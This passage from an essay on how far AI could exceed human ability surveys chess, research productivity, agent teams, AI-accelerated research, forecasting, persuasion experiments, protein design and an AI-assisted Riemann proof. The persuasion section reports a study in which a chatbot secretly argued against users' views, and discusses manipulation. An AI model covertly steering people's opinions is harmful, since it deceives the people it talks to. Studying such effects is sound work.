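Chess programs let us measure how much extra computing power helps. A common rule of thumb is that a program gains 50 to 70 rating points each time its computing power doubles, though the gain shrinks at high speeds. At 60 points per doubling, a program with twice the power scores about 59 per cent against the original, and one with a thousand times the power, which is about ten doublings or 600 points, scores about 97 per cent. If the gain never shrank, multiplying the power by 300 million would add about 1,700 points, roughly the gap between a casual player and Kasparov.

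In chess, then, more computation can substitute for better judgement, but each equal improvement requires twice as much computing power as the last. Better methods can achieve the same strength with far less. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten, performing at about the level of a world champion. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Its better judgement of positions made up for a search about 10,000 times slower, a difference of some 13 doublings.

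Chess suits computers unusually well because a program can always search further and the rules determine exactly who has won. Extra computing power may help less in fields where nobody can list the possible moves.

### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers, so productivity had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. They also found falling productivity in crops, medicine and individual companies, and estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years across the American economy.

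There were between 21 and 22 doublings over that period, so each one needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose a hundred times as many people, or copies, started working on chips, and progress was initially a hundred times faster. In the first year they would achieve almost 16 doublings instead of the usual half of one, which is about 31 times the normal pace rather than 100 times, because each doubling is harder than the last. In the second year they would achieve fewer than 5. The size of atoms would stop real transistors from shrinking long before that, so these numbers only illustrate how the returns decline.

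Bloom's results show that adding researchers can substitute for better ideas for a long time. Chips improved at a steady rate for four decades because the industry kept hiring researchers. Copies of an AI could matter so much for the same reason. The chip industry needed its research effort to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and the capacity to run agents has just grown by 360 per cent in a year.

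### Teams of agents

In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, tested whether more AI agents produce better work by comparing single agents with teams in 180 combinations of model, task and type of team. On a financial analysis task that splits into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Agents that worked without checking each other also let many more errors into the final answer than a single agent did. The difference between the two tasks is what we would expect from Amdahl's argument, with the added problem that sharing work takes effort.

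In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a project in which extra copies of an AI helped at one stage but not at another. He had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, the agents progressed quickly because each could work on a different failure. But compiling Linux was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra 15 added nothing. Carlini solved the problem by using an existing compiler for most of Linux and giving each agent a different part of the rest. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and cost about $20,000 to write.

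Carlini, not the agents, worked out how to divide the job. If agents could do this reliably, running many copies would be useful in many more fields, so this kind of skill may matter more than adding copies.

Groups can also be too large to agree. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata*, a Croatian news report, describes a game designed by researchers from NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent sees only part of a national flag, and the group must agree on the country. Teams of 16 did best. Smaller teams had too little evidence between them, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best size would surely differ for another task or a better system of communication. But the camps are a good example of correlated errors, because each agent that joined one made the camp's opinion look better supported without adding any evidence.

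### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's research is the largest real test so far of what many capable AI workers can add. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation from August to October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before.

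Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI use, but was very unsure of that share. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, and fully independent AI work played a smaller part. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

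The result also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

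Progress at twice the old rate is a small gain compared with the increase in AI labour. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, 12 times the labour with the same computing power would make progress 3.9 times as fast. METR considered the staff ratings very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. If that continued for a year, their use would grow about 4,000-fold, and nobody expects progress to grow nearly as much.

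Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and this extra power would explain part of the speed-up. He puts AI's share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli is writing about the power used to test ideas. On either view, more AI workers could have their full effect only with more experiments or better models. Anthropic's models also improved over the same year, so the estimate can't separate the effect of more AI workers from that of better ones.

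### When more attempts are enough

More copies can make up for weaker thinking when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Suppose a copy has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular proof in a day. If 5,000 copies try independently, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one will succeed that day, and a proof checker can identify a correct proof. A model ten times as likely to succeed would need about a tenth as many copies for the same chance of success.

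But if the chance is one in 10¹⁵ per copy per day, 300 million copies working for a year would have about one chance in 9,000. The only practical way to solve a problem like that is to improve each copy's chances. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he doubted that a building full of hack writers could produce a great novel.

If nobody can check the answers, a group of copies has to rely on its own judgement, and adding copies makes good judgement better and bad judgement worse. Suppose copies vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company should enter a new market, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently. The majority of 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. If the copies share the same mistakes, the majority may do little better than a single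 copy, even when each is right 60 per cent of the time.

Karnofsky's argument can hold even if numbers can't always replace insight. Most of the work that makes a country rich or powerful consists of separate jobs whose results people can check, such as repairing software, designing parts, answering customers and keeping accounts. A few hundred million AI copies with ordinary human ability would do at least as much of this work as the same number of people, since the copies don't sleep. Their numbers would help much less if success depended on a single brilliant idea. But a population that can do the ordinary work of a large country, and share what one member learns with all the others at once, would not need many brilliant ideas to become very powerful.

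## How much room there is above human ability, field by field

In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly asks why we assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us, when it could be only slightly higher or we could already have reached it. Nobody knows how close people are to the limit for intelligence as a whole, but we often know for a single field. People are far below the limit at mental arithmetic, but they have reached it at noughts and crosses. A careful eight-year-old who makes no mistakes never loses, so even three hundred million copies of an AI would be no better at the game.

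### Perfect play

A game is *solved* once someone has worked out how it ends when both sides play perfectly. In 2007, 18 years after starting work on checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that perfect play ends in a draw. Their program, Chinook, never makes a losing move, so even a superintelligence could only draw with it. The best people had come close to that level without computers. Marion Tinsley, a mathematician who dominated the game from the 1950s to the 1990s, lost seven games in 45 years, two of them to Chinook. A superintelligence might beat ordinary players more often than Chinook does, by choosing positions where people tend to make mistakes, but it could hardly have played better than Tinsley.

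Nobody has solved chess, but the best programs are so far ahead of us that it takes handicap games to show how large their lead is. In 2007 a program called Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each game and still won their match by 5½ to 2½. In 2020 a stronger program, Komodo, gave the grandmaster David Smerdon a knight and lost 5–1. Since 2024, versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap games have regularly beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight, though mostly when both sides have only a few minutes.

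Each side starts a chess game with 39 points of material, by the usual count of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen. So the best programs can give up a knight, about 8 per cent of their army, in a fast game and still beat a grandmaster. A program that started without its queen, or 23 per cent of its army, would almost certainly lose to a careful grandmaster who had hours to think. In chess, an enormous lead in skill makes up for only a modest disadvantage in resources. Life outside chess is less restrictive, because a chess program can't invent a new piece, whereas Pizarro's men brought weapons the Inca had never seen.

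### Chance

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy by squared error. If you give an event a 70 per cent chance, your error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets an error of 0.25.

Suppose the event's true probability is *p* and you forecast *q*. Your expected error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

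A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is *p*(1 − *p*) plus the squared difference between the forecast and the event's true probability, *p*. Forecasting exactly *p* removes the second term, but no forecaster can reduce the first. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the best possible expected score is therefore 0.21. Someone who forecasts 0.6 can expect 0.22, which is only slightly worse. It would take about 340 such questions for the perfect forecaster's lead to be twice its standard error.

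The "true" probability depends on what a forecaster could know. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine that tossed a coin so precisely that it always landed the same way up, although a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. The limit of 0.21 applies to everyone who has the same information. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters faces a higher limit on an election than an AI that could talk to every voter.

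### Chaos

In some systems, most famously the weather, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every 1.5 days, starting data a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 15 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Data a million times more accurate extend it by about 30 days. Each further day requires multiplying the accuracy by the same factor, so a mind with far better instruments and far more computing power still could not tell you whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

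There may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, so that beyond some point better data barely improve the forecast. Most meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Forecasts have gained roughly one useful day per decade since the 1980s and still have some room to improve, but a superintelligence could reach the limit and then get no further. It could do better by acting on the world than by predicting it, as we do when we build a roof to keep out the rain.

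### Forecasting world events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think people are close to the ceiling in two fields where others expect AI to far surpass them. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their reason is that both fields have a high *irreducible error*, the part of the error that comes from chance, like the 0.21 in the example above.

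In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, put the average error of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) at 0.081 and that of the best AI model at 0.101. It expected the models to catch up around November 2026. Tools built on top of the models also improve their forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the five best bots in an autumn 2025 tournament beat a plain model by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the gain from good tools was equivalent to about nine months of progress.

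Companies now sell AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, FutureSearch, a question that will not be settled until 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. A rival, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. One question can't show which forecaster is most accurate, and all three may be wrong, but getting an answer close to the expert's in five minutes is still useful.

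Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes what ForecastBench measures. Some of the benchmark's questions ask about data series, such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that AI has built-in advantages on these, because it has plenty of past data to learn from and gets quick feedback. The other questions come from public forecasting sites and are supposed to concern real-world events, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that some of these are also data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable, because an AI could match superforecasters' average score while doing worse than them on new political crises, where there is little data.

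Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses an attempt to use film takings to measure how much prediction markets add to simpler methods. If you know that one film is showing on three screens and another on ten thousand, you already know most of what you need to predict their takings, so even a very good forecaster adds little. The essay concludes that ordinary gains in forecasting are still possible, but that we shouldn't expect miracles.

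Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics has held so far. AI was once well behind the best people and is now nearly level with them, and none of these results puts it far ahead. But the prediction hasn't been tested rigorously, because detecting a small lead takes hundreds of questions, and a question about an election takes months to settle.

### Persuasion in the laboratory

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and expert persuaders, with 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international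 competition. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

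The AI moved people by about 13 points, over 50% more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved only slightly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to human message length and speed, it lost its lead and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the fast AI did better because it could make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slow one. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

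So AI's advantage here is speed, as in Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and the gap is a practical one. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that human slowness doesn't matter in most fields, but it does in persuasion by text. Their prediction also allowed for teams with simple tools, whereas the debaters in the experiment worked alone, and the platform blocked copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. A team of debaters with a file of prepared answers might have closed much of the gap.

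In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that asking people to give up a £20 bonus is a weak test, because people often give to charity of their own accord. Nobody has run the strong test, which might mean talking people into a ruinous investment and would be hard to run ethically. It would also be closer to what Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls manipulation, which deceives people, than to persuasion, which gives them reasons they can inspect and reject.

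### Persuasion outside the laboratory

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also paid participants to listen, so neither the AI nor the human persuaders had to attract an audience.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without a captive audience. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to spend eight weeks using either an ordinary chatbot or one that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Some of those with the ordinary chatbot also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of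 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

The AI's reach therefore matters as much as its skill. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million messages before the American midterm elections of November 2026, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, a little over 1 per cent. If each conversation had moved opinion by 21 points, the average shift among everyone the firm texted would have been about a quarter of a point. A secretly biased chatbot that a whole country used every day might shift opinion more, and a 1-point shift across an electorate can decide a close election.

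In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for any sign of superhuman persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, who still did worse than the polls predicted. Foreign governments did no better. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles, though experts warned that some interference may not have been discovered yet.

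The advertisements are weak evidence about conversation because most were pictures and videos, some too absurd to believe. The low response to texts is better evidence. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is one of the few skills without clear right answers for which we can compare laboratory scores with real results, and here the scores predicted those results poorly. An AI that people already trust and talk to every day would persuade them more easily than a stranger sending texts, but nobody has measured how much more easily.

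### Designing proteins

Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids, and they fold into shapes that determine what they do. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than anyone could test. People can do very little protein design unaided, so the useful comparison is between a general AI model and people who use specialised programs.

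OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models design protein shapes by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, some of them involved in cancer and immune disease, and asked it for small proteins that would attach to them. Onava, a partner laboratory, tested 322 candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, attached to their target. Of these, 18 attached to one target and only one to another. In a separate test, the model rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still worked.

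Specialised programs did part of the work in the main experiment. One wrote the amino-acid sequences, and others chose which candidates to make. OpenAI also acknowledged that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised program from 2023, reported a higher success rate, although both rates depend on how strictly the researchers filtered their designs. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* adds that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI responds that, for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 places, and both showed signs of attaching.

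The computer tests give an uneven picture. The figures below come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* (2026).

| Computer test | GPT-6 models | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Working out where a small molecule attaches | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

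A general model had an uneven profile of abilities within a single field. It beat specialised programs at two tasks but did much worse than they did at a third. A biologist might have expected the third task to be the easiest for a machine, because programs such as AlphaFold had largely solved it by 2020.

### Whether thinking is what holds us back

Kelly uses the term *thinkism* for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything written about them and thinking hard, because the necessary facts aren't in the literature and someone has to do experiments to find them.

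The protein results partly support Kelly's argument. OpenAI's model couldn't tell which of its designs would work, so Onava had to make and test them. But better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. At a success rate of 10.9 per cent, a laboratory has to test 20 designs for a 90 per cent chance that at least one attaches. At 50 per cent, four would be enough. A protein that attaches still needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Kelly's argument is weakest in mathematics, where the AI systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026 needed no experiments.

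In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as we are to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants are clever, and their brains are more than ten thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but they have hardly more control over the world than mice do. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the review as an example of the case against a single scale.

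The elephant shows that a bigger brain doesn't always bring more power. But the example is less reassuring than it seems, because elephants can't build on each other's inventions as people and AI models can. The persuasion studies support Davis better. An AI can be clearly better than champion debaters at changing minds and still have almost no effect on an election, because hardly anyone replies to its messages.

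Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed from economics the idea of *marginal returns*, the extra output from one more unit of something when everything else stays the same. For example, more pilots won't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking how much more intelligence would help in each field, and what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. His candidates include slow experiments, missing data, human laws and habits, the laws of physics, and chaotic systems, which he thinks even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can now.

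The room above human ability can differ by field, so asking about each field is more useful than asking whether superintelligence could do anything or nothing. Going beyond human ability would bring almost no gain in checkers, a small gain in long-range weather forecasting, and a large one in mathematics. Amodei expects very large gains in biology, where he thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, partly by inventing better ways of experimenting. No one has yet seen progress at about ten times the normal speed, and as the head of an AI company he has an incentive to be optimistic.

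### Work that nobody can easily check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. This is unfair to his essay, which lists the bottlenecks at length. Their disagreement with him is mostly about how quickly the bottlenecks will ease. In medicine, for example, they say the important question is whether regulators and researchers can make drug trials faster and more efficient, since AI may speed up drug discovery anyway.

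Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected. Rejection is weak evidence, since journals and conferences reject most human papers too, but these reviewers had no doubt about their decisions. The group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

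In this section's results, AI's lead over people is mostly larger where attempts are easy to judge than in open-ended work. AI is far above people in chess and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and in both fields a computer can judge every attempt. It has no clear lead in geopolitics, where one question may take a year to settle. Persuasion is an exception, because changing someone's mind in conversation is open-ended work, yet AI beat every group of experts at it.

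Narayanan and Kapoor's broader prediction, that AI would "blow past human performance" in relatively few real tasks, has held up less well than their two specific ones. They argued that human performance should include what people can do with AI, but conceded that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Some of the mathematics of 2026 was already like that, with a model finding the central idea by itself. If the fields differ because of how easily developers can check answers during training, a better way of checking could change that quickly, but no improvement in training will help if the difference comes from chance or chaos.

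## Whether anything would stay beyond human understanding

At least one of the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 appeared in a form that nobody could explain, including the mathematician who had worked on it. It may just have been a messy first draft, or it may be an early example of something that no explanation could make people understand. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks the second possibility can be ruled out. He argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any other being can.

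### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gave his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can raise. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some concepts might still need a special kind of brain. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, and extraterrestrials may likewise comprehend things that we never could, however much memory we added. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain can only be another computer, connected to the rest by electrical and chemical signals. If someone were born without the part that people need in order to feel love, he argues, a device that calculated the same signals and sent them to the same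 places would give that person the ability. He thinks the same holds for mathematical insight.

This also answers Bostrom, who expected a digital mind to have dedicated machinery for fields such as engineering. On Deutsch's view, we could build that machinery and attach it to ourselves. But then his claim is about what people could become, and it would hold for apes too. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a human intellect, though he considers doing so highly immoral. If the gap between us and a superintelligence is only as permanent as the gap between apes and us, that is little reassurance to people who have not been modified.

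Patel asked whether everyone is a universal explainer, given that more than a fifth of American adults in a national survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and the wish to acquire it. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that this might be because parents respond, without noticing, to some unknown trait that the twins share. His explanation is strained, and he hardly needs it, because people whose brains differ in speed and memory could still all be universal in his sense.

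### Genius dogs

The claim that brains can run any program goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. For example, to add one to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, it changes it to 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or nothing, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and someone who had never heard of binary could follow them. Turing showed that a single machine of this kind, given enough tape, can simulate every other. Hassabis relied on this idea when he argued against LeCun that human intelligence is general.

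In an online post, *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) took the idea to an extreme. He imagined training twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then copying their brains into a simulation on a planet-sized computer. The simulated dogs run up and down a tape and carry out the simple instructions written on it, and the program on the tape simulates the brain of a human genius. Because dogs get bored and make mistakes, the output is whatever most of them choose, and any dog that disagrees gets an electric shock.

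Voting reduces errors more than one might expect. If twenty dogs each make a mistake at one step in twenty, independently of the others, at least half of them will be wrong on the same step about once in 90 million steps. That is still far too often for a program with trillions of steps, but with a hundred dogs it would happen less than once in 10³⁷ steps.

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever reach a human insight. The dogs in Bostrom's kennel produce works of genius because they are running somebody else's program, not thinking their own thoughts faster. People could run an AI's program in the same way, so in principle we could reach any answer that a computer can. This assumes that a computer could do whatever a brain does, which Bostrom took for granted and the physicist Roger Penrose denies. It also assumes that we have the program and a great deal of time.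 If an AI does 10¹⁴ operations a second, Karnofsky's figure for a human-level AI, a person doing one operation a second would take about three million years to reproduce one second of its thinking.

None of the poodles understands the genius's thoughts. If anyone does, it is the simulated genius, and a person who took the dogs' place would understand no more than they did. So the argument from Turing machines rules out an in-principle gap in the ability to compute an answer, but not in the ability to understand it.

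### Finite minds and closed problems

Critics of Deutsch also point out that Turing's universal machine has an unlimited tape, whereas a person has a small working memory and perhaps eighty years. If a theory is too large for anyone to hold in mind, a limit of quantity becomes a limit of kind. Deutsch accepts that some calculations would take longer than the universe will last, but he thinks tools can deal with the rest. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he quotes a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

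Written notes help because we can read them back in portions small enough to think about. This works for an explanation that can be divided, such as a long proof made of lemmas (intermediate results) that each make sense separately. It works less well for a judgement that depends on more small considerations than we can keep in mind at once. Deutsch could answer that good explanations replace many facts with a few ideas, as Newton's law of gravity did for the motions of the planets. They often do, but the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that every truth has such an explanation.

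The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Rats are closed to things that monkeys grasp, and monkeys to things that we grasp, so he thought some things could be closed to us too. We can't find neurons by looking inward or experience by looking at a brain, and reasoning from what we see in a brain only leads to more facts about neurons. McGinn concluded that whatever connects the two is an ordinary part of nature, which another kind of mind might find simple.

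The step about reasoning is the doubtful one. Physicists have arrived at curved space-time and quantum fields, which are unlike anything we perceive, so it is hard to say in advance what people can't infer. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't even ask questions about electrons, whereas we can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness.

Deutsch objects more broadly that if we could never understand some part of the world, even with better tools, it might as well be magic to us, and anyone could excuse any failure by declaring the problem beyond human understanding. Researchers would be foolish to give up on a problem because McGinn might be right, but his view could be useless to them and still be true.

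Deutsch also treats the ability to explain as all or nothing. In his view, a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest is running a more sophisticated program than a man telling a story about the wolf, but only the man is being creative. However, a computer that can run any program may still lack the one that invents explanations, and there could be minds that invent some kinds of explanation and not others. Philosophers are unlikely to settle this by argument. A better test is whether people can learn something that a machine has worked out for itself.

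### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it may have ideas that no person has had. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) by finding patterns in the network's internal activity that went with particular choices of move. They kept only the ideas that were new and teachable. An idea counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than those of strong human players. It counted as teachable if a weaker network, after training on positions that illustrated it, got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same type.

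Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions.

The study had four players and no control group, so we can't tell how much of their gain came from getting used to the puzzles. The second filter removed any idea that a weaker network failed to learn, so AlphaZero may have other ideas that no grandmaster could learn. The players saw AlphaZero's moves but not the reasons for them, so they may have learned what to play without learning why. Still, the study suggests that people can learn at least some of what a machine has discovered on its own. Chess makes this easier because each idea has to appear as a single move on a board that the player already understands.

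### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly they do so. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, in the form that the important zeros of a function now called the *Riemann zeta function* all lie on one line.

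On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note rather than a paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic axioms, and that programmers have written separate versions of the kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

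The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed the proof within a day. Michael Rubinstein (2026) records his own checks at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.48 million definitions and theorems the result depends on.

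According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports.

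Alpöge started from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. To show that a set has few points, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero several times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point counts three times, there are at most four points. More repeats would lower the limit further. But repeats are defined by differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

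Working with Claude, Alpöge looked for a substitute in *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift in a chain acting like one more repeat. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* lifts, or a thousand for the numbers up to a million. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) calls this the decisive creative leap. Here the AI supplied a central idea that people can state in a sentence, but it is difficult to understand why such an enormous construction holds together.

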